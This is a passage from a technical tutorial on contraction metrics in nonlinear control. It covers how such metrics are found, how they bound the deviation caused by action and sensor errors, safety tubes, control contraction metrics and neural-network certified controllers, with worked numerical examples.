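Over a short time h, the loop turns a displacement δ into approximately (I + hA)δ, so the logarithmic norm μ(A) is the fastest rate at which any displacement can grow at that instant. Unlike an ordinary matrix norm, it can be negative. A loop contracts at rate c in a fixed norm if μ(A(x)) ≤ −c at every state x.

For ordinary distance, the logarithmic norm μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A, and in the example it is +1. For a constant metric M = ΘᵀΘ, the test uses ΘAΘ⁻¹, the Jacobian in the coordinates z = Θx. With Θ = diag(1, 4), the logarithmic norm is −0.5, which matches the rate from the matrix inequality. If Θ varies with the state, the matrix to test is (Θ̇ + ΘA)Θ⁻¹, where Θ̇ is the rate of change of Θ.

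Davydov and colleagues also prove an equivalent test that needs no Jacobian. For a constant metric P, it requires every pair of states x and y to satisfy

(x − y)ᵀP(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ −c(x − y)ᵀP(x − y),

where f is the right-hand side of the closed loop. This is useful for networks built from rectified linear units, whose outputs are continuous but have kinks where no derivative exists. The authors extend their equivalences to such functions. They also point out that computing Jacobians can be expensive for large networks.

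### Finding a metric

#### Constant metrics

A constant metric is the natural first metric to try. For a linear loop, the textbook method is to solve PA + AᵀP = −I for P, which has a positive definite solution whenever the loop is stable. Tsukamoto and colleagues show that this P is a contraction metric with rate 1/(2λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of P. In the example, P has rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 4.5), which gives a rate of 0.106. This rate is valid, but the metric diag(1, 16) gives one nearly five times as high for the same loop.

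Convex optimisation usually does better. For a fixed c, the contraction inequality is linear in the entries of M, so a solver can find a constant M that works or show that none exists. Repeating the search with different values of c finds the best rate. The same problem can include limits on a and b, which keep the solver from choosing an extremely lopsided metric to get a slightly faster rate. This approach relies on the policy being fixed, because a joint search for controller and metric multiplies unknowns together.

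A constant metric can also show that a nonlinear loop contracts, because with M constant the inequality is also linear in A. If every Jacobian of the loop is a weighted average of a few extreme matrices, checking those matrices is enough. For example, if u = −2x₂ is replaced with any smooth function of x₂ whose slope stays between −3 and −2, the metric diag(1, 16) gives rates of 0.79 and 0.5 at the two extremes, so the nonlinear loop contracts at a rate of at least 0.5.

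In *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, Preciado (2026) trained metrics that vary with the state, some of them neural networks. He then found that constant metrics were enough for the polynomial benchmark and for the smallest region of a physical model. More flexible metrics are harder to check, so it makes sense to try a constant metric first and train a network only if that fails.

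#### Metrics from the structure of the system

The example is a cascade, in which x₂ affects x₁ but x₁ does not affect x₂. Each part contracts by itself at rate 1. It is often easy to find a metric for such systems by hand, by putting more weight on the part that drives the other. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove that a cascade of two contracting parts contracts if the coupling between them is bounded, and the argument extends to longer chains.

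The inertia matrix H of a mechanical system is a natural metric. It gives the kinetic energy for each velocity and varies with the joint positions. For a standard tracking controller on a robot arm, Tsukamoto and colleagues use H to measure differences in velocity. As the arm moves, the terms from the change in H and from the velocity-dependent forces cancel, leaving the controller's damping. The proof treats the arm's actual motion as a given function of time, so it shows that the arm converges to the target motion, but not that every pair of trajectories of the original loop converges.

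Reusing the matrix from a quadratic Lyapunov function as a contraction metric is less safe. One of their examples is dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁² − x₂. The squared distance from zero, x₁² + x₂², decays at rate 2 because the nonlinear terms cancel. At the state (0, 2), however, a small displacement in x₁ grows at rate 1. Ordinary distance therefore proves that every trajectory converges to zero but fails the contraction test, so a different metric is needed.

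#### Polynomial metrics from sums of squares

If the dynamics are polynomial, M(x) can be a matrix of polynomials with unknown coefficients. Deciding whether a polynomial in several variables is nonnegative everywhere is hard in general. Checking whether it is a sum of squares of other polynomials is much easier, and any polynomial that is such a sum is nonnegative. *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics* (Aylward, Parrilo and Slotine, 2008) uses this check to automate the search for M(x).

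They first choose a degree for the entries of M. With two states and degree 2, M has 18 unknown coefficients. They then form R = MA + AᵀM + Ṁ, whose entries depend linearly on those coefficients. A solver searches for coefficients that make both yᵀMy and −yᵀRy sums of squares, where y is a vector of extra variables, with a small margin so that M and −R are strictly positive definite. To find the rate, they repeat the search with βM added to R and increase β until the search fails. Their β is the decay rate of the squared length, so c = β/2.

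For a model of airflow and pressure in a jet engine under feedback control, the search failed with constant and quadratic metrics but succeeded with degree-4 metrics in about half a second. The best β was 0.818, which corresponds to a contraction rate of 0.409.

Their second example is the Van der Pol oscillator with position x₁ and velocity x₂, where dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −(x₁² + k)x₂ − x₁. No constant metric works over the whole plane. If b is the off-diagonal entry of M, the top-left entry of R is −2b(1 + 2x₁x₂). This entry changes sign at x₁x₂ = −0.5 unless b = 0, in which case it is zero everywhere. The obstacle disappears on a smaller region where x₁x₂ stays above −0.5. Degree-4 metrics worked over the whole plane for all five positive values of k that they tried, from 0.001 to 10.

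For negative k, the oscillator settles into a repeating motion, so no contraction metric can exist. The search found none, but at k = −0.01 and −0.001 the solver reported numerical problems rather than infeasibility. Aylward and colleagues recommend checking the eigenvalues of the returned matrices over a range of states, which guards against mistaking such a result for a valid metric.

A failed search does not disprove contraction. A suitable metric might need a higher degree or might not be polynomial at all, and some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The problem also grows quickly with the number of states, so the method suits small systems with polynomial dynamics. Bounding the effect of action errors requires an upper bound b on the metric M, but Aylward and colleagues require only a lower bound. A positive definite polynomial matrix that isn't constant grows without limit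 over the whole space, so for such a metric b exists only on a bounded region.

#### Other norms for networks

Some systems are easier to analyse if we measure a displacement by its largest coordinate in absolute value, or by the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, instead of by its Euclidean length. For the largest-coordinate norm, the logarithmic norm of A is the largest row total, where each total is the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries. The sum norm uses column totals instead.

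Consider 100 units that all receive a signal from the first one, with dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + 0.9 tanh(x₁). The slope of tanh is at most 1, so in each row of the Jacobian, the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries is at most −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. The network therefore contracts at rate 0.1 in the largest-coordinate norm. It fails the Euclidean test because the symmetric part of the Jacobian at x₁ = 0 has an eigenvalue of about +3.95. A small displacement of the first unit spreads to the other 99, which can increase the Euclidean distance between two trajectories even while their largest coordinate difference shrinks.

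Davydov and colleagues list traffic networks, chemical reaction networks and Hopfield neural networks among the systems for which such norms work well. They also say that the largest-coordinate norm may describe the effect of bounded disturbances more accurately in large systems. This norm does not improve the rate in the two-state example. The weights (1, 4) give a rate of zero, and only the heavier weights (1, 8) recover the rate of 0.5.

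Aminzare and Sontag (2014) restrict their tutorial to norms that do not depend on the state or time. This keeps the calculation simple but excludes some contracting loops. For dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²), every fixed norm is a multiple of |x|, and the contraction test fails with any of them at x = 2, so this loop needs a metric that varies with x.

### From small displacements to finite distances

The contraction inequality describes infinitesimal displacements. To compare two trajectories a distance D apart, join their starting points with a straight segment. Its metric length is at most √b × D. If each small piece of the path shrinks at rate c, the metric length at time t is at most √b × D × e^(−ct), and dividing by √a converts it back to ordinary distance:

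|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ √(b/a) × e^(−ct) × D.

In the two-state example, the factor √(b/a) is 4, so the bound is 4e^(−0.5t)D. This bound is conservative, since the largest actual amplification is about 1.57.

This argument needs the inequality to hold along the whole path joining the two trajectories. In the two-goal system dx/dt = x − x³, trajectories resting at 1 and −1 each stay in a contraction region, but the gap between them never shrinks because every path joining them passes through zero, where displacements grow.

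Preciado requires every point on the initial path, not just the two ends, to stay in the contraction region as it moves with the dynamics, for as long as the bound is to hold. A convex, forward invariant region is sufficient, because convexity puts the initial segment inside the region and invariance keeps its points there. Invariance must be proved separately, because trajectories can leave a region where the contraction inequality holds.

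Harapanahalli and colleagues use a slightly different condition, which requires the shortest path between the two trajectories, as measured by the metric, to lie inside the region at each moment. If the metric is constant, this path is a straight line, so in a convex region the condition holds whenever both trajectories stay inside. If the metric varies, the path can curve out of the region even when both ends are in it, much as the shortest flight between two cities on the same latitude passes closer to the pole.

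Aylward and colleagues restate a theorem of Lohmiller and Slotine that avoids the search for an invariant region when there is a single reference trajectory. If the ball of states within a fixed metric distance of the reference always lies in the contraction region as it moves, every trajectory that starts in the ball stays in it and converges to the reference.

Actuator limits make the choice of region important even in the two-state example. Suppose the motor can produce actions only between −1 and 1. It can then carry out the policy u = −2x₂ only where |x₂| ≤ 0.5. Outside that strip the action stays at its limit, so its slope is zero and displacements in x₂ grow. The strip is convex, and without action errors it is also forward invariant because dx₂/dt = −x₂ inside it. The bound 4e^(−0.5t)D therefore holds for any two trajectories that start in the strip. A trajectory that starts with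 x₂ above 1 escapes because even the strongest action is too weak to bring it back.

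## Calculating how much action error a certificate allows

A contraction certificate supplies a rate c and metric bounds a and b. We can combine these with the strength of the actuators' effect on the state to bound how far a given action error can push the system from its reference trajectory. Solving that bound for the action error gives the largest error guaranteed to keep the system within a task's tolerance.

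### The deviation bound

Let x′ follow the closed loop without errors, so dx′/dt = f(x′, π(x′)), and let x follow it with an action error e(t) of size at most ε, so dx/dt = f(x, π(x) + e(t)). The input sensitivity L is the largest change in dx/dt per unit change in the action, so the error changes dx/dt by at most Lε. Let the metric distance D be the length of the shortest path between x and x′, as measured by M.

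Over a short time h, the loop without errors would shrink D to about (1 − ch)D. Meanwhile the error displaces x by at most Lεh in ordinary distance, which is at most √b Lεh in metric length. Adding the two effects gives

dD/dt ≤ −cD + √b Lε,

and the comparison lemma turns this into

D(t) ≤ exp(−ct) D(0) + √b Lε (1 − exp(−ct))/c.

Ordinary distance is at most D/√a. If the two trajectories start together, then

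|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ √(b/a) Lε (1 − exp(−ct))/c,

which never exceeds √(b/a) Lε/c, however long the run. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove the same bound for a general disturbance by spreading it evenly along the path between the trajectories. As in the case without errors, the path has to stay inside the contraction region.

In discrete time, L is the largest change in the next state per unit change in the action. Each step gives D(t+1) ≤ ρD(t) + √b Lε, and summing the geometric series gives a deviation of at most Cε/(1 − ρ), where C = √(b/a) L.

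### How tight the bound is

In the two-state loop, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₂ + u with u = −2x₂. The action enters with coefficient 1, so L = 1. The metric diag(1, 16) has √(b/a) = 4 and rate 0.5, so the bound is 4ε/0.5 = 8ε.

The true worst case is about 4.1ε. A constant error ε moves x₂ to ε and x₁ to 4ε, which is a distance of √17 ε. No other pattern of errors moves the state farther, because a positive error raises both x₁ and x₂ at every later time.

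The bound is about twice the actual deviation, for two reasons. The inequality applies the slowest rate, 0.5, in every direction, so it allows a metric length of 8ε when the actual length is 5.7ε. The conversion to ordinary distance then treats the whole deviation as if it lay in x₁, where metric and ordinary length agree. Part of it lies in x₂, so the ordinary length is only 4.1ε.

Other metrics for the same loop give quite different bounds:

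| Metric | Rate c | √(b/a) | Deviation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 9) | 0.33 | 3 | 9ε |
| diag(1, 16) | 0.5 | 4 | 8ε |
| diag(1, 400) | 0.9 | 20 | 22ε |
| P from PA + AᵀP = −I | 0.106 | 4.2 | 40ε |

The metric with the fastest rate is a poor choice here because its bound is nearly three times that of diag(1, 16). The best metric for tolerating action errors is the one with the smallest √(b/a)/c. Among metrics of the form diag(1, m²), the bound is m²ε/(m − 2), which is smallest at m = 4.

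Even the worst of these bounds is far better than one that ignores contraction. If we know only that the loop's velocity changes by at most G per unit change in state, the bound Tsukamoto and colleagues give for trajectories with the same starting state is Lε(exp(Gt) − 1)/G. The two-state loop has G = 4.24, so this bound is 16ε after one time unit and more than 300 million ε after five. It grows this quickly because G measures how strongly the velocity depends on the state, and is the same whether feedback pulls trajectories together or drives them apart.

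### What a published quadrotor certificate allows

Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a neural-network controller and metric for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. They verified contraction over a whole region by bounding the networks' outputs on boxes of states. Their constants are a = 1, b = 50 and c = 0.1. Thrust, roll, pitch and yaw are state variables, and the inputs are their rates of change, so L = 1.

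The published constants do not include an error allowance, but we can calculate one from them. The deviation bound is √50 ε/0.1, or about 71ε. The verified region limits roll and pitch to ±π/8, which is 22.5 degrees or 0.393 radians. If the reference flies level, the deviation can reach 0.393 radians before leaving that range, so ε must stay below about 0.0055. If all of the error were in the roll rate, that would be 0.3 degrees per second. If the reference rolls to 10 degrees, less of the range is left for deviation, and the allowance falls to about 0.0031.

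Short flights can tolerate larger action errors, because with c = 0.1 the bound takes tens of seconds to approach its limit. After one second it has reached only 6.7ε, so a one-second manoeuvre around level flight could tolerate errors of about 0.058.

A small initial deviation does not reduce the allowed action error. The bound on D(t) is a weighted average of D(0) and √b Lε/c, so D never exceeds the larger of the two. For the quadrotor, an initial deviation of up to 0.393/√50, or about 0.056, fits within the same limit.

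The 0.0055 limit comes from the certificate, and the simulated aircraft may well tolerate more. Harapanahalli and colleagues chose a, b and c before training as requirements for the metric, so the trained metric could have a smaller ratio than 50. They report that the controller brought back some simulated trajectories that had left the verified region, and they suggest that the verification overestimates the worst case. If so, the loop is more robust than the certificate can prove.

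A factor of 71 is unusually large for a contraction certificate. In a cart-pole example by Tsukamoto and colleagues, learning error and disturbance together change the velocity by up to 0.75. The deviation bound is 3.15(1 − exp(−0.60t)), which approaches 3.15, or 4.2 times the 0.75. They trained one network to imitate a contracting tracking controller and another to output planned actions without the tracking correction. The first network's tracking error stayed under the bound, while the second's grew over time. These errors are averages over 50 simulations, though, so they don't show whether the bound held in every run, as a worst-case bound should.

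Designers can also search directly for a small gain from disturbance to state, instead of calculating the gain afterwards from a contraction rate and two metric bounds. *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2021) proves that, under a stated assumption, this gives a tighter bound than the ordinary approach. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) trains neural networks for the same purpose. In simulations of four systems, including a quadrotor, the tracking errors stayed within the precomputed bounds.

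### Errors that grow with the deviation

A learned policy is usually most accurate near its training data, so its error can grow as the state drifts away. Suppose the action error is at most ε₀ + ε₁|x − x′|. Since |x − x′| is at most D/√a, the inequality for D becomes

dD/dt ≤ −(c − √(b/a) Lε₁) D + √b Lε₀.

This has the same form as before, with the lower rate c′ = c − √(b/a) Lε₁, so the long-run deviation is at most √(b/a) Lε₀/c′. Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control*, require c′ to be positive, so the guarantee fails once √(b/a) Lε₁ reaches c, however small ε₀ is.

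In the two-state loop, c′ = 0.5 − 4ε₁. The bound rises from 8ε₀ at ε₁ = 0 to 13ε₀ at 0.05 and 40ε₀ at 0.1, and there is no bound once ε₁ reaches 0.125. The loop itself tolerates about twice that value. The action error (4x₁ + x₂)/17, which has ε₁ = 0.243, cancels the restoring motion along the line x₁ = 4x₂, so deviations on that line never decay. No action error with a smaller ε₁ can prevent deviations from decaying. The quadrotor certificate fails at ε₁ = 0.1/√50, or about 0.014.

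These limits are hard to meet with general-purpose estimates of learning error. In one that Tsukamoto and colleagues describe, the error at a new state is at most the largest error on the training data plus the distance to the nearest training state times the sum of the expert's and learner's Lipschitz constants. In the two-state loop, the expert's constant is 2. If the learner's is also 2 and the training data cover the reference trajectory, the estimate gives ε₁ = 4, which is 32 times the limit. The estimate is this pessimistic because it allows the two policies' actions to change in opposite directions at their maximum rates. Bounding the slope of the difference between the policies avoids this.

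It is sometimes better to set ε₁ = 0. For the learner that adds 0.01 sin(300x₂) to the expert's action, the slope of the difference is far above 0.125, but ε₀ = 0.01 with ε₁ = 0 gives a deviation of at most 0.08.

### From a faulty observation to a safety margin

The deviation bound can show that a given sensor error won't cause a collision. A sensor error of at most d causes an action error of at most Kd, where K is the largest change in the policy's output per unit change in its input. Adding the imitation error and the motor error to Kd gives ε, the bound on the total action error. The state then stays in a tube of radius r = √(b/a) Lε/c around the nominal trajectory, which is the reference trajectory without errors. If every point of that trajectory is more than r from the nearest unsafe state, the system cannot reach an unsafe state.

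In the two-state loop, K is 2. If the sensor error is at most 0.02, the motor error is at most 0.01 and there is no imitation error, then ε = 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05 and r = 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, so unsafe states must be more than 0.4 from the nominal trajectory. With a margin of 0.5, the total allowance would be 0.5/8 = 0.0625. Subtracting the motor error leaves 0.0525, and dividing that by K gives an allowed sensor error of just over 0.026.

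The action bound has to hold throughout the tube, but the tube's size depends on the action bound. Choosing the radius first avoids this circularity. One then proves a bound ε for all states and permitted observations in the tube of that radius, and checks that √(b/a) Lε/c does not exceed the radius. To leave the tube, the state would have to cross its boundary while the action bound still applied, and the deviation bound rules this out. Testing the network only on observations recorded along the nominal trajectory is not enough, because errors will carry the system to nearby states.

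Many systems estimate their state from several measurements, and the estimate has errors. *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026) shows that, for systems with fewer actuators than degrees of freedom, the perceived tracking error stays within a tube if the estimation error is bounded. The perceived error is the distance from the estimated state to the reference. The true state can be further from the reference by as much as the estimation error, so the safety margin has to include that error too.

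Random noise weakens the conclusion. For Gaussian white noise, Tsukamoto and colleagues bound the mean squared deviation and, from it, the probability that the deviation exceeds a given radius at time t. Because this bound applies to a single moment, a system with a low probability of being outside the tube at each moment can still be likely to leave it at some point during a long run.

### What else safety requires

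#### A safe nominal trajectory

To ensure that the reference is safe, Tsukamoto and colleagues plan with tightened constraints. The planner may use a state only if the entire ball of radius r(t) around it is allowed, where r(t) is the deviation bound at time t. They used r(t) = 0.125(1 − exp(−0.30t)) in a simulation of several spacecraft moving among circular obstacles, and a network trained on such plans satisfied the constraints in the run they show.

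Other methods use a set of safe states instead of a margin around one trajectory. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes two such methods. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes in advance the largest invariant set within the constraints. A predictive safety filter avoids that computation. It certifies a state by finding a backup trajectory from that state into a smaller set already known to be safe.

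#### A tube inside the contraction region

The tube must also lie inside the contraction region, but metric tubes are awkward to compute. Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest a simpler check. If every state within ordinary distance R of the reference is in the region, then so is every state within metric distance √a R. The tube given by the deviation bound therefore passes if √(b/a) Lε/c is less than R. A tube that passes also keeps the state in the region, so no separate proof of forward invariance is needed for that reference.

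#### Enough actuator authority

The deviation bound assumes that the actuators can carry out the policy's corrections. For example, suppose dx/dt = 2x + u with |u| at most 1. At x = 0.5, the strongest correction, u = −1, only cancels the growth. Recovery requires |x| below 0.5, because beyond that the state moves away from zero whatever the controller does. If errors can cancel up to 0.2 of the input, only 0.8 remains for the correction and the limit falls to 0.4.

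The contraction region can be even smaller. The policy u = −3x gives dx/dt = −x, which contracts at rate 1, but it reaches the actuator limit at |x| = 1/3. Between 1/3 and 0.5, the state still returns to zero without errors, but neighbouring trajectories move apart. An error of 0.2 produces a tube of radius 0.2, which fits inside the contraction region. A steeper policy, u = −12x, contracts at rate 10 and reduces the tube's radius to 0.02, but its contraction region ends at |x| = 1/12.

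When the reference is moving, its actions use some of the available input. *Guaranteed Trajectory Tracking under Learned Dynamics with Contraction Metrics and Disturbance Estimation* (2021) uses a bound on the feedback needed within a given metric distance of the reference. This bound is proportional to the distance. The planner can then limit the reference's actions to the input left after setting aside enough for feedback.

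In the two-state loop with ε = 0.05, the tube has a metric radius of 0.4. The metric gives x₂ four times the weight of x₁, so x₂ stays within 0.1 of its reference and the feedback is at most 0.2. If the motor's limit is 1, the feedback and the action error of 0.05 leave 0.75 for the reference action. Using the ordinary radius of 0.4 for x₂ instead would raise the bound on the feedback to 0.8 and leave only 0.15.

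The quadrotor certificate does not account for actuator limits, which Harapanahalli and colleagues leave to future work. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) gives a condition that includes them. At every state in the safe set, some action must be within the actuator's limits and strong enough to counter the disturbance, and the controller must choose such actions without abrupt jumps. In the scalar example with errors of up to 0.2, suitable actions exist as long as |x| is at most 0.4.

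### Enforcing incremental ISS inside a safe set

A tube covers only one reference trajectory at a time. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap, November 2026) presents a controller that keeps every trajectory from a chosen set of starting states inside a safe set and makes the closed loop incrementally ISS there. It applies to systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where g is known and the controller learns f from data.

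The method stretches the safe set so that its boundary lies infinitely far away. If h(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and x_c is a point inside, the new coordinate is z = (x − x_c)/h(x). For the interval between −1 and 1, with h = 1 − x² and x_c = 0, the state 0.5 maps to 0.67, 0.9 to 4.7 and 0.99 to about 50. A controller that keeps z bounded keeps x away from the boundary. The straight line from x_c to any safe state must stay in the safe set, and h must satisfy a condition on how it changes along such lines. The set may be non-convex and does not have to contain a resting point of the uncontrolled system.

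The control law subtracts the learned estimate of f, pulls z towards zero with gain λ, and adds damping against the remaining model error. It also accepts an external input v, such as a command to follow a path. The designer chooses a radius M and checks two conditions. The first ensures that v and the model error cannot push z beyond M. The second requires λ to exceed L_D, a bound on how much the model error and damping terms can differ between two trajectories relative to the distance between them in z. With κ = λ − L_D, that distance is at most exp(−κt/2) times its initial value, plus 1/κ times the largest difference in v between the two trajectories.

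An earlier design by Sangeerth and colleagues bounded the model error separately on each trajectory, which left a constant gap in the guarantee even under identical inputs. The new proof removes this gap by bounding the difference between the two errors, which goes to zero as the trajectories meet.

An error e in the action u acts as an extra external input J(x)g(x)e, where J is the Jacobian of the map from x to z. For the guarantee to hold, the total external input, including this term, must stay within the limit assumed for v. In the interval example with g = 1 and M = 2, the controller keeps |x| below 0.78. An action error of 0.01 is equivalent to an external input of 0.01 at the centre of that range and about 0.11 at its edge.

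The guarantee holds with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ for n state variables, where the designer chooses p. This is the probability that the data yield a sufficiently accurate model. If they do, the guarantee covers all admissible trajectories for all time. The guarantee depends on the assumptions behind a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function together with its uncertainty. Each component of f must belong to the class of functions defined by a known kernel and have a known bound on its norm in that class, and the measurements of f must have independent Gaussian noise. The norm bound is the doubtful assumption in practice, because f is unknown. Sangeerth and colleagues estimated the bound from their simulation model, which a user with a real machine may not have. They repeated the learning step on 200 independent data sets and found no violation of the resulting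 error bounds.

They tested the controller on two simulated systems with two states each, using 1,500 noisy samples and p = 0.001, which gives a probability of at least 0.998. For a Van der Pol oscillator with a five-lobed safe set, κ was 0.55. Two trajectories that started in different lobes and received the same input stayed in the safe set and converged. An earlier neural-network design also kept both trajectories in the safe set, but it violated its stability conditions on about a third of the test samples and took 21 minutes to train, compared with 19 seconds for the new design. In the second system, a predator-prey model with κ = 1.10, the two trajectories received slightly different inputs and settled a small distance apart, within the bound.

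The method does not apply to most robots, because g must have full row rank, meaning the actuators can push every state variable directly. A motor changes a robot's velocity directly but its position only through that velocity. Even the two-state loop fails the condition, because it has one input for two states. The design also limits v but not u. An engineer can calculate the largest action required within the radius M and compare it with what the motors can deliver, but if the motors cannot deliver it, the proof no longer applies.

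## Finding a controller and a contraction metric together

Most robots have fewer actuators than state variables, so a controller can influence some variables only through others. An engineer who has a model of such a robot but no controller yet can't apply the contraction test, because the test needs a closed loop. The engineer has to find the controller and the metric together, and a poor choice of one can leave no workable choice of the other.

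### The directions the input cannot reach

Manchester and Slotine (2015), in *Control Contraction Metrics*, begin by asking whether any controller could make the system contract. They consider control-affine systems, dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u, in which the action enters linearly. Let A be the Jacobian of these dynamics with the action held fixed. If a displacement δ of the state makes the controller change its action by δu, then dδ/dt = Aδ + Bδu, and the squared length δᵀMδ changes at the rate

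δᵀ(MA + AᵀM + Ṁ)δ + 2δᵀMBδu.

Feedback affects only the last term. If δᵀMB is not zero, a large enough δu with the right sign makes the total as negative as required. If δᵀMB = 0, the displacement is at right angles to every input direction, as measured by M, and no feedback can shorten it at that instant. Such displacements must shrink by themselves:

if δᵀMB = 0 and δ ≠ 0, then δᵀ(MA + AᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM)δ < 0.

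A control contraction metric is a metric with uniform bounds a and b that satisfies this condition for every state and action. If such a metric exists and a technical condition discussed below holds, some feedback controller can make the system converge to any feasible reference trajectory at rate c, with overshoot √(b/a).

Having a control contraction metric is a stronger property than being able to stabilise one point. Manchester and Slotine give a planar system in which a simple feedback law brings every state to the origin. The system also has resting points at (3, √3) and (3, −√3), but no action can change x₂ on the line x₂ = 0, so a state on that line can never reach either of them. The system therefore has no control contraction metric.

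The two-state system used so far, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₂ + u, is unstable without a policy but has such a metric, diag(1, 16). In this metric, the displacements at right angles to the input are the multiples of (1, 0). They shrink at rate 1, so the condition holds for every c below 1.

Off-diagonal entries can raise this limit. Let W, the inverse of M, have rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). The displacement at right angles to the input in the metric M is now (1, −0.5), and its negative x₂ component pushes x₁ back. The displacement's metric length shrinks at rate 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the condition holds for every c below 3.

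### Making the search convex

If K is the slope of the unknown policy, the contraction inequality contains the product MBK, in which one unknown multiplies another. Manchester and Slotine remove the product by multiplying the inequality by W = M⁻¹ on both sides and writing Y = KW. Since Ẇ = −WṀW, the result is

AW + WAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ − Ẇ + 2cW ≺ 0,

where ≺ 0 means that every eigenvalue is negative. Both unknowns now appear linearly, so the search is convex, and K = YW⁻¹ recovers the feedback gain. By contrast, the control Lyapunov functions of a nonlinear system, which play a similar role for a single target point, need not form a convex or even a connected set.

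A simpler version replaces Y with −½ρBᵀ, where ρ is a single number at each state, and gives the gain K = −½ρBᵀM. For the two-state system with the W above, c = 2 requires ρ = 8, and the policy is u = −2.67x₁ − 5.33x₂. The metric has √(b/a) = 1.73, so an action error of ε causes a deviation of at most 0.87ε. The earlier policy u = −2x₂ had a bound of 8ε with its best diagonal metric. Most of the improvement comes from choosing the policy as well as the metric.

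For a nonlinear system, the inequality must hold at infinitely many states, so Manchester and Slotine restrict W and ρ to polynomials and use sums of squares. In a three-state example, they also required that, near the origin, the controller match the linear quadratic regulator, a standard optimal design for linear models. The search took about 0.4 seconds. The two controllers behaved almost identically from the starting state (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). From (9, 9, 9), the linear regulator diverged after about two seconds, while the new controller converged. However, the metric in this example is not uniformly bounded over the whole space, so the kind of action-error bound above applies only on a bounded region.

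### The Killing condition

The reference may require any action, so the inequality has to hold for every u. The action can affect it in two ways: it moves the state to places where M is different, and it changes A if B depends on the state. Manchester and Slotine's stronger version of the theory requires the two effects to cancel for each column bᵢ of B:

∂M/∂bᵢ + (∂bᵢ/∂x)ᵀM + M(∂bᵢ/∂x) = 0,

where ∂M/∂bᵢ is the rate at which M changes as the state moves along bᵢ. Moving the state along an input direction then leaves all metric lengths unchanged. Geometers call such directions Killing fields, after the mathematician Wilhelm Killing.

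If the inputs drive only the last m state variables, each with constant strength, the condition requires that M not depend on those variables. For the ten-state quadrotor from the previous section, whose inputs drive thrust, roll, pitch and yaw, the metric can therefore vary only with position and velocity.

The original theorem did not require this condition and needed a correction. *An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"* (Manchester and Chaffey, 2017) gives the counterexample dx/dt = −x + x²u with M = 1. The input has no effect at x = 0, where displacements shrink by themselves, so the original condition holds. But x = 1 with u = 1 is a feasible reference, and a system at zero can never reach it. The theorem is correct if B has constant rank m, so that no input loses its effect at any state, or if the Killing condition holds together with the requirement on unreachable directions.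 In the counterexample, the left-hand side of the Killing condition is 4x rather than the required zero, so the condition would have excluded this metric.

### Why the controller may need a shortest path

The gain K specifies how the action should change for a tiny displacement of the state. For a finite deviation, the controller adds up these changes along a path from the reference state x* to the current state x. The total can depend on the path, in which case K is not the derivative of any policy that depends only on the current state. If K = (x₂, 0), for example, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the action by 0.5 along a straight line, by 0 if x₁ changes first, and by 1 if x₂ changes first.

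Manchester and Slotine use the shortest path in the metric, called a geodesic, because its length is the distance that must shrink. If M is constant, the geodesic is a straight line. Otherwise, the controller must solve an optimisation problem at each update to find it. At some states, two paths can tie for shortest and the action may jump, but these states have zero total volume.

Requiring K to be the slope of a policy would avoid the online calculation, but because K = YW⁻¹, the search would no longer be jointly convex in W and Y. Without this requirement, the convex search finds a metric reliably, but the robot has to do the calculation while it is moving.

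Harapanahalli and colleagues later avoided computing the geodesic by training a policy π directly. To follow a reference with state x* and action u*, they apply the action π(x) − π(x*) + u*. The last two terms act as an input that does not depend on x, and under the Killing condition such an input does not affect contraction. The controller needs only two evaluations of the network per update, but the training problem is no longer convex.

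### Training both networks on the inequality

*Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric* (Sun, Jha and Fan, 2020) gave up convexity earlier, and many later neural methods follow its design. One network produces a matrix C(x), and the inverse metric is W(x) = C(x)ᵀC(x) + 0.1I, so W is always positive definite, with eigenvalues of at least 0.1.

The controller is

u = u* + K₂ tanh(K₁(x − x*)),

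where two further networks compute the matrices K₁ and K₂ from x and x*. When x = x*, the correction is zero whatever the weights are, so the reference is always a possible trajectory of the closed loop. If the loop contracts, every other trajectory converges to it. All three networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

#### The loss

The loss has four terms. The main one penalises violations of the contraction inequality for the closed loop. Another penalises eigenvalues of W above 10, which limits the overshoot √(b/a) to 10 if the penalty reaches zero everywhere. The remaining two apply to the metric alone. One penalises any failure of errors to shrink on their own in directions the controller cannot reach, and the other penalises departures from a form of the Killing condition restricted to those directions.

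In theory the main term is enough, but when Sun and colleagues trained on it alone, only about 1% of the points satisfied the inequality. With the extra terms, nearly all did. The extra terms probably help by steering the metric towards one for which some controller can satisfy the inequality, while the main term alone has to improve two networks that each depend on the other. *Enhanced Robust Tracking Control* (2025) likewise attributes the plain joint search's poor performance to its very large search space, and imposes a stronger condition on the metric.

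Sun and colleagues measure a violation by drawing random unit vectors p and averaging the positive part of pᵀNp, where N is the matrix that should have no positive eigenvalue. This takes little compute, but it can miss growth confined to a narrow range of directions. If N = diag(1, −100), about 94% of random unit vectors show no violation. Computing the largest eigenvalue after training detects such cases.

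#### The samples

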